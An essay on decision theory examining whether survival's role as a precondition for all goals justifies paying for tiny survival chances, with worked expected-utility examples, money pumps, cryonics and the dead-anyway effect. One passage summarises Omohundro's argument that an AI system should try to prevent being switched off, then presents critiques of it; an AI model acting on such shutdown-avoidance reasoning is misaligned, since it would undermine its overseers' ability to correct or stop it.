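# Survival as an Instrumental Good: Expected Utility, Tiny Chances and the Money-Pump Objection

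## The argument, the objection and the ideas they use

The premise of the survival argument is that a person has to be alive to achieve or enjoy the things she values. Its conclusion is that she should pay for any chance of staying alive, however small, before spending money on anything else. People make this argument in discussions of life extension and of cryonics, the practice of preserving a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival. The objection is that a person who reasons this way will keep paying for smaller and smaller chances until she has nothing left. The objector adds that this makes her a money pump, meaning someone whose own preferences allow a trader to drain her of money. Both the argument and the objection belong to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

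Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, traces the reasoning to Robert Ettinger, the physics instructor whose 1964 book made the first serious proposal to freeze the dead. Ettinger thought the prize so large that "even slender odds would be worth embracing". In its simplest form, his argument requires no estimate of the odds. If freezing fails, the frozen person stays dead, as she would have if buried; if it works, she is far better off. An option that can only match or beat the alternative is worth taking at any probability above zero. But this holds only if freezing is free. If it costs money, a person who pays and never wakes has lost something, so the size of the chance matters. Story reports that many advocates consider the cost insignificant, as a few dollars would be beside a real chance of winning trillions.

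### The magic bean

An exchange about cryonics shows what goes wrong when an argument ignores the size of the chance. A defender argued that anyone who thinks living forever is worth money can reasonably sign up even if the procedure is unlikely to work, because burial and cremation are even less likely to bring them back. A sceptic replied with the example of a $1,000 magic bean. The seller promises that whoever eats it will return to life straight after death in perfect physical and mental health. By the same reasoning, people should buy the bean, since the probability that it is magical is not quite zero and going without it offers an even smaller chance of coming back. Most reasonable people would not buy it. The sceptic's explanation was that the probability is so low that even an enormous payoff leaves the purchase with little expected value, and that $1,000 has better uses.

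The defender conceded having put the point too strongly and restated it with a figure. Suppose a person values her life at $10 million. Then even a fairly small chance of revival justifies the expense. The figure does more than soften the claim, because it sets a limit on her willingness to pay, the most she would give up for a stated increase in her chance of survival. A probability p of revival is now worth p × $10 million to her, and the bean costs $1,000, so she breaks even at

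p = 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 1/10,000.

She should buy the bean if she thinks its chance of working is better than 1 in 10,000, and refuse if she thinks it is worse. A stranger's unsupported promise justifies a probability far below that. A seller with several working beans could easily offer better evidence by feeding one to somebody about to die. The restated claim is sensible, but it is no longer the survival argument, because it supports taking only some small chances.

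### The steps

Set out in full, the survival argument runs as follows.

1. A person must be alive to achieve or enjoy anything else she values.
2. So survival is worth more to her than any of those other things.
3. So any chance of survival, however small, is worth more to her than any of them.
4. So she should pay for tiny chances of survival, whatever else the money could have bought.

The opening premise concerns instrumental value, the value something has because it helps to bring about something else. Money and hammers have instrumental value. Final value is the value something has for its own sake, and love is a standard example of something people value in this way. A person may value being alive in both ways, but the argument uses only instrumental value. *Immortality a practical guide*, an online handbook on avoiding death, states a modest version of the premise, that a very long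 life gives a person more opportunity to pursue many of the goals she may have, such as reducing the risk of human extinction.

Even if a woman needs to survive to get anything else she wants, it takes an argument to show that survival is worth more to her than anything else. Another argument is needed to get from the value of survival to the value of a chance of survival. She may value her life far above her car and still refuse to give up the car for a one-in-a-billion improvement in her odds of seeing next year.

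The claim about tiny chances is closely related to fanaticism, the view that any sure finite good is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently large good, however tiny the chance. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates it with a moral choice between saving one life for certain and creating a tiny probability of infinitely many future lives. Expected value theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, favours the tiny probability. Fanaticism has serious defenders, but they rely on the size of the possible good, and the survival argument so far includes only the claim that survival is a precondition of other things.

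The objection also goes in steps.

1. A person who accepts the survival argument will pay a given price for any increase in her chance of survival, however small the increase.
2. A seller can always offer her a further increase, smaller than the last, at the same price.
3. So she will go on paying without limit, for less and less.
4. Anyone who does this is a money pump, and rational preferences do not make a person a money pump.
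5. So a rational person does not accept the survival argument.

For example, suppose each purchase costs $1,000, and the increases are 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in a million, each a tenth of the one before. After a hundred purchases she has spent $100,000, and after a thousand, $1 million. Yet however many increases she buys, they never add up to more than 1 in 9,000. The person who values her life at $10 million avoids this trouble. She breaks even on the first offer and stops there, because the second is worth only $100 to her.

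### Prospects, utility and the axioms

We need a few terms to say exactly what, if anything, is wrong with the endless buyer. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how good the outcome is in the person's own view. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Expected utility theory holds that a rational person prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility.

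Suppose a woman can spend her savings on a treatment that raises her chance of survival from 90 to 91 per cent. There are three possible outcomes: she lives and keeps her savings (A), she lives but has spent them (B), or she dies (C). Let their utilities be 100, 98 and 0. Keeping the money has an expected utility of 0.90 × 100 = 90, while paying for the treatment has an expected utility of 0.91 × 98 = 89.18. She should therefore keep the money, even though she ranks B far above C. If she minded losing her savings less, and B had a utility of 99, paying would have the higher expected utility, at 90.09.

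In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) derives expected utility theory from four axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences. Anyone who satisfies all four will choose among prospects with finitely many possible outcomes as if she were maximising expected utility. The same three outcomes illustrate the axioms.

- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, she prefers one or she is indifferent between them. She can't simply have no view about how A compares with a gamble between B and C.
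- **Transitivity.** If she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. Since she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse. With the utilities above, a 99 per cent chance of A and a 1 per cent chance of C comes to 99, which beats B's 98. A 97 per cent chance of A comes to 97 and loses to it.

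Continuity is the most important axiom here. Someone who would not accept even the slightest extra risk of death for any amount of money violates it. She prefers B, which keeps her alive for certain, to every gamble between A and C, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of C. No assignment of ordinary numbers to A, B and C can represent her preferences.

### How a money pump works

The classic money pump works on someone whose preferences form a cycle. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, where the letters now stand for any three things she might own. She starts with A. A trader offers her C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. She accepts each offer because she prefers what she is offered to what she has. She ends up with A again, three dollars poorer, and the trader can start over. The dollar stands for any sum small enough that she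 would pay it to get the thing she prefers.

Circular preferences are less strange than they look. Gustafsson describes an academic in 1955 who is offered three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the more prestigious post when the pay differs by $500, but the better-paid one when it differs by $1,000. His preferences therefore form a circle, and the dean can charge him $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the dean has $60 and the academic has the contract he started with. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the original example in 1955, and the term "money pump" dates from 1965.

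A money-pump argument proves someone irrational only if she is rational in other respects, knows in advance what offers are coming, and still ends up paying for something she could have kept for free. She must know the offers in advance because a trader who knows more than his customer can take money even from sensible people. Gustafsson therefore finds the simple three-trade version unconvincing, since a person who knows all three offers are coming can see where they lead and refuse. He constructs other versions that exploit people who look ahead.

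The endless buyer doesn't obviously trade in a circle, because each payment leaves her poorer but slightly more likely to live. Her empty bank account alone therefore doesn't make her a money pump in the strict sense. Money pumps also support some axioms better than others. Gustafsson claims compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity only something that is almost one. A person who refuses every extra risk of death gives up continuity.

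### Two sincere statements of the argument

In *Immortalist Utilitarianism*, Anissimov comes close to holding the view under attack, and unusually he calculates the expected utility. He measures the value of a life in "utiles", units of utility, with five ordinary days worth about 1,000, so eighty years are worth around 6 million. He puts the chance of revival after cryonic preservation at 0.1 per cent and the chance of a cure for ageing after that at 10 per cent, which gives a 0.01 per cent chance of both. If both happen, he expects a life of about 10,000 years, worth an extra 744 million utiles. The expected gain is therefore 74,400 utiles. He supposes that paying the insurance premiums means forgoing pleasures worth 10,000 utiles, and concludes that signing up makes sense.

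Anissimov makes two slips in his arithmetic. He says he divides by the probability when he multiplies by it, and he subtracts the cost of 10,000 utiles from the total for refusing instead of the total for signing up. With both corrected, signing up comes to 6,064,400 utiles and refusing to 6,000,000, so his conclusion still holds on his own estimates. But by the same reasoning, he should turn down a bad enough bet. At a tenth of his probability, the gain would be 7,440 utiles, which is less than the cost.

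A long enough life could remove that stopping point. Later in the essay, Anissimov allows that lifespans might run to millions or billions of years. At his rate of 1,000 utiles for five days, a billion years would justify the same premiums at a probability of roughly one in seven billion.

The essay *Immortalism* takes this further but rejects the crudest form of the view, the rule "preserve my life at any cost", because it would forbid firefighting and stop a parent from jumping into a lake to save a child. The essay instead judges an action by how it changes the expected years of life of each person it affects. It multiplies each change by a weight for how much that person matters to you, adds up the results and subtracts any other drawbacks. You should act if the total is above zero. Your own years have a weight of 1. In one worked example a stranger's years have a weight of 0.51, so two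 strangers with as long left to live as you would narrowly outweigh you.

So far, survival has a finite value that other goods can outweigh. The next claim is that if there is any prospect of escaping death, the number of life-years a person can expect has no limit, so even a slight chance of success outweighs all competing goods. Giving each year a finite weight doesn't prevent this, because the number of years is unlimited. Suppose an attempt to escape death uses up the equivalent of sixty years of life and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The attempt is justified if success would bring more than 60 million years of life, and a longer life can compensate for a smaller chance.

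Few people are tempted by that in their own case. Econlib (2008) described a gamble in which you live forever at your current age with probability p and otherwise die immediately and painlessly. If happiness stays roughly level over time, maximizing expected utility seems to require accepting the gamble even when p is tiny. The economics blogger who posed the question could not easily accept a p below one third, and would have been unenthusiastic at one half even if entirely selfish. Someone who reacts this way either does not value extra years in proportion to their number or does not choose by expected utility.

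### Four versions of the argument

"Survival is worth more than anything else" can mean several things, and they lead to different behaviour when the chances become small.

- **Large finite value.** Survival is worth a great deal, such as $10 million, but a small enough chance of it is not worth a given price.
- **Infinite value.** Survival, or at least living forever, is worth infinitely much, so that any finite cost is acceptable, as *Immortality a practical guide* concludes on certain assumptions.
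- **Strict priority.** The person ranks prospects by survival chance first and lets everything else do no more than break ties.
- **Value that grows without limit with length of life.** Every life has a finite value, but a long enough one can make up for any reduction in the chance of getting it, as in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, where a penny buys a slightly smaller chance of a vastly longer life.

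## Why being needed for every goal does not put survival above every goal

Even if a woman must be alive to have anything she values, it does not follow that being alive is worth more to her than anything else. A simple model of her choice shows why.

Suppose that everything she cares about requires her to survive the coming year, and that if she dies the outcome has a value of zero. Write s for her survival chance, the probability that she lives through the year, and V for the value of her life if she does. V covers everything she would get out of living, including her work, her friendships and all her later years. Her expected utility is then

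s × V + (1 − s) × 0 = s × V.

Suppose her probability of survival, s, is 0.80 and the value of her life if she survives, V, is 100, so her expected utility is 80. A treatment that raises s by 5 per cent, to 0.84, raises her expected utility to 84. Anything that makes her life 5 per cent better if she survives does the same, because 0.80 × 105 is also 84, so she has no reason to prefer the treatment. Every good in the model depends on survival, but survival has no priority, because expected utility is the product of s and V and a given percentage change in either has the same effect.

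Paying for safety raises s but lowers V, because the money can no longer buy other things the person would enjoy. It is worth paying if s rises by a larger factor than V falls. The woman in the earlier example kept her savings because the treatment would have raised s by about 1.1 per cent, but paying for it would have lowered V by 2 per cent.

The same rule applies to tiny chances. If s is 0.80 and someone offers to raise it by one in a billion, she should give up at most about one part in 800 million of what her life is worth to her.

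Survival seems special because a person loses everything if her chance of surviving, s, falls to zero, however good her life would have been. But she also gets nothing if V, the value of her life if she survives, falls to zero. Her need to be alive for every goal explains only what she would lose if s fell to zero. A safer car or a further medical test usually changes s by a small amount, so to decide whether to buy one, she needs to know how big the change is and what she would have to give up.

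### Food, time and a working mind

A person needs food, time and a working mind, as well as survival, for nearly every goal. If being necessary for every goal put something above every goal, all of these would have to come first, which is impossible.

Suppose an operation would raise a patient's chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.84 but lower her chance of keeping her mental faculties, if she survives, from 0.95 to 0.85. If her goals require both life and a sound mind, a rule of putting necessary things first implies both that she should have the operation and that she should refuse it. In the model, her expected utility is s × m × V, where s is her chance of survival, m is her chance of keeping a sound mind if she survives, and V is her expected utility if she has both. The operation lowers s × m from 0.76 to 0.714, so she should refuse it.

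Few people would object to treating survival without a mind as worth nothing. Nagel (1970) observes in *Death* that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling into an immediate coma that ends in death twenty years later, without waking. He also describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mental condition of a contented infant. Although the man survives and is content, Nagel considers his loss almost as severe as death.

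The food that keeps a person from starving matters only because it keeps her alive, so a defender of the survival argument could call it part of survival and not a rival to it. That reply doesn't work for time, because she can't use the hours she spends staying alive for anything else. If a woman is awake for sixteen hours a day, values all those hours equally and gets nothing out of exercise except safety, an hour of exercise a day takes away a sixteenth of V. To be worth it, the exercise would have to raise her survival chance from 0.80 to more than 0.853.

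Money, like survival, is useful for almost everything, but Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and he won't give these up even for a large gain. Thorstad is criticising an argument about the pursuit of power, but the survival argument makes a similar leap when it infers that a person would pursue survival at the expense of every goal because life helps with all of them.

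### What a means can be worth

If a woman wants to survive only because survival lets her have other things, all of survival's value to her comes from those things. Suppose her life would contain goods worth 100 to her: 40 from her family, 30 from her work, 20 from travel and 10 from music. Certain survival is then worth 100 more to her than certain death. It can't be worth more than that, because she values survival only for those four goods.

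Survival is still worth more than any one of a person's goals, because it serves them all, and to that extent the claim that survival is worth more than anything else is true. But people usually choose between a goal and some change in their chance of survival, and only rarely between a goal and survival itself. If the woman gives up music, the value of her goals, V, falls from 100 to 90, and her chance of survival, s, must rise from 0.80 to about 0.89 to compensate. A smaller increase is not worth her music, even though music is the least of the things she lives for.

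Someone who put survival above all four goods together would give up music for a little more safety, then travel, then her work and finally her family. V would then be zero, and if she valued survival only as a means, she would have no reason left to care whether she survived.

The value of survival also depends on how much life a person expects to have left. The essay *How much should we value life?* estimates that the risk of dying in a car costs about $250 a year for someone who expects to live 50 years, and about $25,000 a year for someone who expects to live 10,000. Both face the same danger on the road, so the difference comes from the amount of life at stake. The figures are rough, since strict proportion would make the second $50,000.

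### Goals that do not need her alive

The model assumes that nothing matters to her if she dies. For most people this is false. Parents want their children to do well after they die. In *Longevity*, MacLean (2024) includes the wish that his children prosper among desires that do not aim at his own happiness, and adds that people value cathedrals, great art and environmental protection partly as a legacy to later generations. Nagel argues that a man can suffer a misfortune without experiencing it, even after his death, for example if his executor ignores his will or the public comes to believe that his brother wrote the books that made him famous. Nagel also thinks that breaking a promise to a dying man injures the dead man.

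A mother wants her daughter to be all right, and this can happen whether or not the mother is alive. If she would rather die leaving her daughter provided for than die leaving her in poverty, the outcomes in which she dies can't all have the same value. This holds even though, as a defender can rightly say, a dead woman enjoys nothing.

Let D stand for the value, by her own lights, of how things go if she dies. Her expected utility becomes

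s × V + (1 − s) × D = D + s × (V − D).

An increase in her chance of survival is now worth the size of the increase multiplied by V − D. Her survival is worth less as a means when more of what she cares about would happen without her.

For example, suppose that 60 of the 100 units in V come from her daughter's education, which depends on her earnings. She has no life insurance, so D is zero. With s at 0.80, her expected utility is 80, and the treatment that raises s to 0.84 would increase it to 84. For the same money, she could buy insurance that would pay for the education if she died. That would raise D to 60 and her expected utility to 80 + 0.20 × 60 = 92. This gain of 12 is three times the gain from the treatment, although the insurance does not improve her chance of survival. Once she has the insurance, the treatment would add only 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 instead of 4.

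If D equals V, survival has no value to her as a means, and if D is greater than V, she has reason to prefer dying. A parent who would rather drown saving a child than live on without the child is in that second position. Such cases are unusual, because most people's goals go better if they are alive. A mother, for example, generally wants to raise her daughter as well as pay for her education. But this supports only the claim that being alive is useful for most of what people want.

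There are also desires that a person must be alive to satisfy but that give her no reason to stay alive. As Gorman (2016) explains, the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that we regard death as bad because it frustrates our desires, but he noticed that it does not frustrate all of them. Wanting to eat whenever one is hungry is no reason to go on living, just as wanting an umbrella when it rains is no reason to hope for rain. Williams called such desires conditional. He called a desire categorical if a person does not hold it merely on the assumption that she will be alive. Categorical desires give her a reason to live. MacLean gives similar examples. He had wanted all his life to see St Petersburg, his grandfather's birthplace, and dying before going there would have been a real loss. He would also like a weekend at the beach next summer, but only on the assumption that he will still be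 alive.

If Williams is right, not everything a person must be alive to enjoy gives her a reason to stay alive, so the survival argument can't count all of it in favour of survival. Someone who thinks that every pleasure makes a life better will reject this and include the meals and the beach in V, but even then they add only what they are worth. In *When Death Comes Too Late*, Hauskeller (2021) summarises Williams as concluding that death is an evil if it comes while we still have something to live for, but that any radically extended life would eventually reach a stage of indifference. Most critics have rejected the prediction about long lives. MacLean doubts it because he sees no reason why someone should tire of *Pride and Prejudice* given long enough between readings.

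The best-known general form of the premise comes from writing on artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to prevent that. Nick Bostrom extends the point to almost any final goal. But Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, also holds that a rational system divides its resources so that spending slightly more on any part would add the same expected utility, so no part automatically takes priority. He also accepts that losing one copy of a system matters less if other copies are pursuing the same goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that a thing can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because he values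 the time it would take more than the wealth. Gallow also calculates that an agent with randomly chosen desires is not especially likely to choose what promotes its survival. Human desires are not random, so we can infer little about people from that result, but his point about trade-offs applies to anyone. At most, the general premise provides a reason to survive, without establishing how strong that reason is.

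### What a defender can reply

One reply is that because death is irreversible, a woman should protect her life first and see to her other goals later. She can earn back lost savings, but she can't recover anything if she dies. This is a good reason to take death seriously, but V already reflects it, because V is the value of her whole future, including any chance to rebuild. If she would soon earn the money back, spending it hardly lowers V, so she should be willing to spend more on safety than if it would leave her poor for the rest of her life.

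A preference for keeping options open does not always favour survival either. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with a bias towards choices that lead to more choices may well play, because the safe option leaves it no further choices.

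A more serious reply is that survival does not matter only as a means. Most people also value being alive for its own sake, and the argument from derived value does not apply to that part of its value. In the best-known statement of this idea, Nagel writes that if we set aside everything that makes a person's experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". He therefore thinks life can be worth living even when it contains more bad than good.

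We can add this to the model by writing F for the value of being alive in itself. Leaving aside goals that outlast her, the woman's expected utility becomes s × (F + V). Suppose F is 50 and V is still 100. Giving up music now removes 10 units out of 150, and a rise in s from 0.80 to about 0.86 makes up for it. Without F, s had to rise to about 0.89. So a person who values life for its own sake should give up more for safety than someone who values it only as a means. There is still a limit, because F is one more amount in the total. Nagel allows that enough particular evils can perhaps outweigh the basic goods of being alive.

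His account of why death is bad also makes its badness a matter of degree. On this view, called the deprivation account, death is bad because it deprives a person of the good things that a longer life would have contained, not because it is an unpleasant condition, since no one is left to be in it. How bad a death is depends on what the person would otherwise have had, which is why Nagel says that Keats, who died in his twenties, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82. Nagel does not conclude that Tolstoy lost little, because he thinks that a person's future seems, from the inside, to have no fixed end, and that death therefore cancels "indefinitely extensive possible goods". A defender could use this to argue that V has no limit. But that conclusion would depend on how much good a life can hold, not on the premise that we need to be alive for everything else.

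*Immortalism* goes further than Nagel and classes death as bad in itself, like injustice, suffering and dishonesty. But people constantly weigh these evils against one another and against ordinary burdens. A country that splits its budget between courts and hospitals has not decided that injustice matters infinitely. The essay concludes from the badness of death that it is rational to try very hard to eliminate it if the chance of success is nontrivial. Someone can accept that and still refuse to pursue a tiny chance.

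The defender may also appeal to how strongly people want to live. MacLean separates this raw desire from having reasons to live. A mortally injured bird, for example, struggles towards safety until it dies. At eighty-five, MacLean's mother had Alzheimer's disease and dismissed any plan more than six months ahead as irrelevant to her, yet she exercised regularly, ate carefully and took her medicine every day. So how strongly someone wants to live is poor evidence of how valuable a longer life would be to her.

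MacLean also doubts that extra years always make a life better. If Uncle Joe and Aunt Tillie both had full and happy lives, he says, the fact that Tillie lived six years longer makes no difference to how good their lives were. This is a judgement about finished lives, and MacLean accepts that Tillie, at the age Joe died, could reasonably have wanted the six years. But she could have wanted them without thinking they were worth any sacrifice. Valuing life for its own sake justifies any sacrifice only if F is infinite, or if nothing else can make up for even the smallest loss of survival chance. Nagel's argument supports neither claim, and most people who value their lives for their own sake still accept the small risk of crossing the road to buy a newspaper.

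## What a small increase in the chance of living is worth

The dollar price of a small increase in the chance of living depends on how much a dollar matters to the person paying. A dollar usually matters less to someone who will not live to spend it, so the price also depends on how likely she is to die.

Let w be a woman's wealth and s, as before, her chance of survival. The values of living and of dying, V and D, now depend on her wealth, so we write them as V(w) and D(w). Raising s by a small amount r is worth r × [V(w) − D(w)] to her.

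Suppose someone offers her that increase for m dollars. Economists call the value of one more dollar the marginal utility of money. Write V′(w) for the marginal utility of money if she lives and D′(w) for its marginal utility if she dies, when its only use is to go to other people. She doesn't know whether she will live, so a dollar is worth the average of the two to her, weighted by their probabilities. She breaks even when her gain equals m times that average, which makes her willingness to pay

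m = r × [V(w) − D(w)] / [s × V′(w) + (1 − s) × D′(w)].

The top of the fraction is how much better it is for her to live than to die, and the bottom is the expected marginal utility of money. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, derive this fraction for a person who cares about her heirs and can't buy insurance.

A rich woman will usually pay more than a poor one for a small increase in her chance of living, because she has a more comfortable life to lose and will miss each dollar less. A woman who cares about her heirs will pay less, because she values what her money can do for them if she dies. Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, counts this negative connection with altruism among the "strikingly bad features" of the standard measure. It would be a bad feature in a measure of how much people's lives matter, but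 it is reasonable for a generous woman to pay less for her own safety when she has other uses for the money.

Unless the fraction's denominator is zero, the price is still proportional to r for small changes, so it shrinks towards zero as r does.

For larger payments, the formula is only a first approximation. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, give an example of someone with a wealth of 50 and a one-in-four chance of dying. Her utility is 10 + 5 ln(w) if she lives and ln(w) if she dies, where w is her wealth and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives a price of about 321 per unit of probability, so cutting her risk from 0.25 to 0.1875 should be worth 0.0625 × 321, or about 20. She would pay only 15.7, because the more she pays, the more each remaining unit of money matters to her. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the high-payment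 effect. They suggest that a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove a risk totalling 0.1 expected deaths, but that a typical person who faced the whole one-in-ten risk alone would be unlikely to spend that much.

### The poisoned glasses

In his game theory textbook, Bonanno (2015) describes a mad scientist who ties his victim to a chair and puts six numbered glasses in front of her, one of which contains a deadly poison. He will roll a die and make her drink from the glass with that number. Bonanno asks how much she would pay the scientist to replace the poison with something harmless, and how much she would pay to replace one poisoned glass if there were four.

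Either replacement raises her survival chance by one sixth. Many people feel that replacing the only poisoned glass is worth more, because they would then be completely safe. Pratt and Zeckhauser mention a similar finding by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman about Russian roulette, in which people valued going from one bullet to none more than going from four to three. Bonanno proves that anyone who would pay more to replace the only poisoned glass violates the axioms of expected utility theory, if she prefers more money to less while alive and doesn't care how much she leaves behind.

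To see why, let living with all her money have a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0. With one poisoned glass, her expected utility is 5/6 if she pays nothing. If she pays, she is certain to live, so she should be willing to pay until the utility of living on what remains falls to 5/6. With four poisoned glasses, her expected utility is 2/6 if she pays nothing. If she pays, she has three chances in six of living on what remains. Since 3/6 × 2/3 = 2/6, she should be willing to pay until the utility of living on what remains falls to 2/3, which means giving up more money than with one poisoned glass.

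How much she would pay depends on how quickly her life gets worse as she gets poorer. Suppose the utility of her life is proportional to the square root of her wealth. She would then pay up to 31 per cent of her wealth to remove the only poisoned glass, keeping (5/6)², or 69 per cent. To remove one of four, she would pay up to 56 per cent, keeping (2/3)², or 44 per cent. The same calculation works for any number of poisoned glasses.

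| Poisoned glasses | Survival chance if she replaces one | Most she would pay, as a share of her wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 5/6 to 1 | 31% |
| 2 | from 4/6 to 5/6 | 36% |
| 3 | from 3/6 to 4/6 | 44% |
| 4 | from 2/6 to 3/6 | 56% |
| 5 | from 1/6 to 2/6 | 75% |
| 6 | from 0 to 1/6 | 100% |

### Why the price rises as death becomes likelier

Pratt and Zeckhauser call the cause of this pattern the dead-anyway effect. A woman who pays to remove one of four poisoned glasses still has an even chance of dying, and if she dies, she would have had no use for the money anyway. If she pays to remove the only poisoned glass, she is certain to live and have less to spend. In the formula, D′(w) is zero for someone who has no use for money after her death, so the denominator is s × V′(w), which shrinks as her chance of survival falls.

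Breyer and Felder examine when the effect holds. If a person has no heirs and can't buy insurance, halving her chance of survival doubles the price she will pay for a small increase in it. If she can buy a fair annuity and is averse to financial risk, the price still rises as her chance of survival falls, but for a different reason. In their model, people pool their savings and the survivors divide the money of those who die. When death is likelier, each survivor receives more, so giving up a dollar matters less to her.

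But the effect can reverse for someone whose family would lose her income if she died. Suppose a mother who can't buy life insurance has savings of $100,000 and expects to earn another $1.5 million if she lives. Let her utility be 2√w if she lives and √w if she dies, where w is the money she or her children have, in thousands of dollars. If she lives, she has 1,600 and her utility is 80; if she dies, her children have 100 and her utility is 10. At those amounts, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her if she dies as if she lives. She would pay about $2.55 for a one-in-a-million increase in her survival chance when that chance is 90 per cent, $1.87 when it is 50 per cent, and $1.40 when she is almost certain to die.

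The evidence on how people behave is mixed. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 questionnaire by Smith and Desvousges in which people in most cases offered more for a reduction in risk when their initial risk was smaller. A later study by Breyer and Grabka used a large panel survey and found no significant effect of age or recent hospital stays on how much people valued extra money. Neither result shows that people are irrational, since the theory allows the price to rise or fall with initial risk.

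### A person who is certain to die

The survival argument is strongest when all six glasses contain poison. Suppose a woman is certain to die soon, has no heirs and wants to buy nothing before she dies. A seller offers her a small chance r of living. Her expected utility is zero if she refuses and r × V(what she has left after paying) if she accepts, which is greater than zero as long as living on what she has left is better than dying. She should therefore pay everything, or all but the little she would need for her life to be worth living, whether the chance is one in six or one in a trillion.

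She should hand over the money even if survival would bring her only one more pleasant afternoon, so the conclusion does not require life to have infinite value. She satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory, including continuity. Pratt and Zeckhauser similarly write that a real patient with a fatal disease may rationally spend virtually all his wealth on a small chance of a cure.

She pays so much because her money is worth nothing to her otherwise. If a rival seller offered a better chance, she should buy that instead, because her money would then have another use. She has reason to pay everything only if she has no other chance of living. Suppose a friend has already given her a one-in-a-million chance, and a seller offers to add one in ten million. That raises her chance of survival by a tenth. With the square-root utility from the glasses, she should pay at most 17 per cent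 of her wealth. If the seller offers to add only one in a billion, she should pay at most 0.2 per cent. The most she should pay approaches zero as the added chance gets smaller, even though she is almost certain to die.

Most people who are certain to die also have some time left in which to use their money. Suppose a woman has one year to live. The year is worth 1 to her if she keeps her savings, which will pay for a comfortable home and visits from her friends, and 0.5 if she gives them up. A seller offers her a one-in-a-million chance of living for 1,000 more years, each worth 1. The chance is worth

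1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.001.

Giving up all her savings would cost her 0.5, which is 500 times the expected gain. If her loss is proportional to what she pays, she should offer at most 0.2 per cent of her savings, or $400 out of $200,000. She should spend everything only if the chance of success were at least 1 in 2,000, or the prize were at least 500,000 years.

Even if her savings would improve her last year by only 1 per cent, spending them all on the chance would lose her ten times as much value as the chance adds. Her savings also have value to her if she can leave them to someone she cares about. In either case, the expected marginal utility of money stays above zero as her chance of survival approaches zero, so she would pay only a finite price for a small chance. The defender's best case therefore applies only to people whose money can't benefit them before they die or anyone else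 afterwards.

Pratt and Zeckhauser also warn governments against spending public money according to what dying patients would pay. A dying patient spends freely because her dollars have lost most of their value to her, but a health service spends dollars that other people could still use. They ask what spending people would agree to before they knew who would be at high risk. If everyone is equally wealthy, they conclude, the last dollar spent on each risk should reduce the chance of death by the same amount, however high or low the initial risk.

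### Compensation for certain death

In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) accepts that no finite sum compensates for certain death but rejects the idea that this makes life infinitely valuable. A defender of the survival argument might rely on that idea to argue that, since no amount of money would persuade her to die, she should pay any sum to protect her life.

Broome was criticising a method governments use to price the harm their projects cause. The method values a loss at the smallest payment the victim would accept as full compensation. If a project will kill a man immediately and he can't leave money to anyone, no finite payment would compensate him, because he couldn't spend it. The project therefore has an infinite cost, even if it would spare millions of people great suffering. Broome thinks it can't be right for a single death to outweigh everything else.

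The economist E. J. Mishan had tried to solve the problem by putting a price on risks of death instead of deaths. Usually nobody knows who will die from a project. Many people face a slightly higher risk, and the government can add up the finite sums they would accept for it. Broome objects that this makes the value of a death depend on ignorance. Suppose a computer has put the names of a project's victims in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, the government can compensate everyone cheaply for the risk and approve the project. If someone opens it, the victims will refuse every offer and the cost becomes infinite. Mishan's method would also rank a project that kills a thousand unidentified people above one that kills a single known person. And if people ignore a risk of one in ten million, the government of a country of 50 million could kill five people at random and record no cost.

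Mishan's defence was that economists should treat each person as the best judge of her own interests, even when she is poorly informed about the danger. Broome replied that the people who are going to die have an interest in refusing every offer but don't know it. Jones-Lee (1979) answered Broome in the same journal with *Trying to value a life: Why Broome does not sweep clean*.

Broome's objection is powerful against a government that knows its project will kill somebody, but much weaker against a person deciding about her own life. If a woman dies in a crash on her way to a friend's wedding, no wedding could have compensated her. But if that made the trip a mistake, she could never go anywhere, and staying at home has its own dangers. She doesn't know whether she will crash, so she has to weigh the chance of it against the pleasure of going.

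Broome imagines measuring losses in roses to show that infinite compensation does not imply infinite value. No number of roses could make up for a major loss, and perhaps none could make up for a day of rain, yet nobody would conclude that a fine day is infinitely valuable. Roses are a poor measure of large losses. Money is a better one, but it can't measure the loss of life either, because a dead person has no use for it.

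Suppose a woman has $500,000 and is in no danger. Her utility is the square root of her wealth if she lives and zero if she dies. A payment c makes up for a risk of death r if (1 − r) × √(500,000 + c) = √500,000.

| Risk of death | Payment she would need |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,002 |
| 1 in 10 | $117,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $1.5 million |
| 99 in 100 | about $5 billion |
| certain | no sum is enough |

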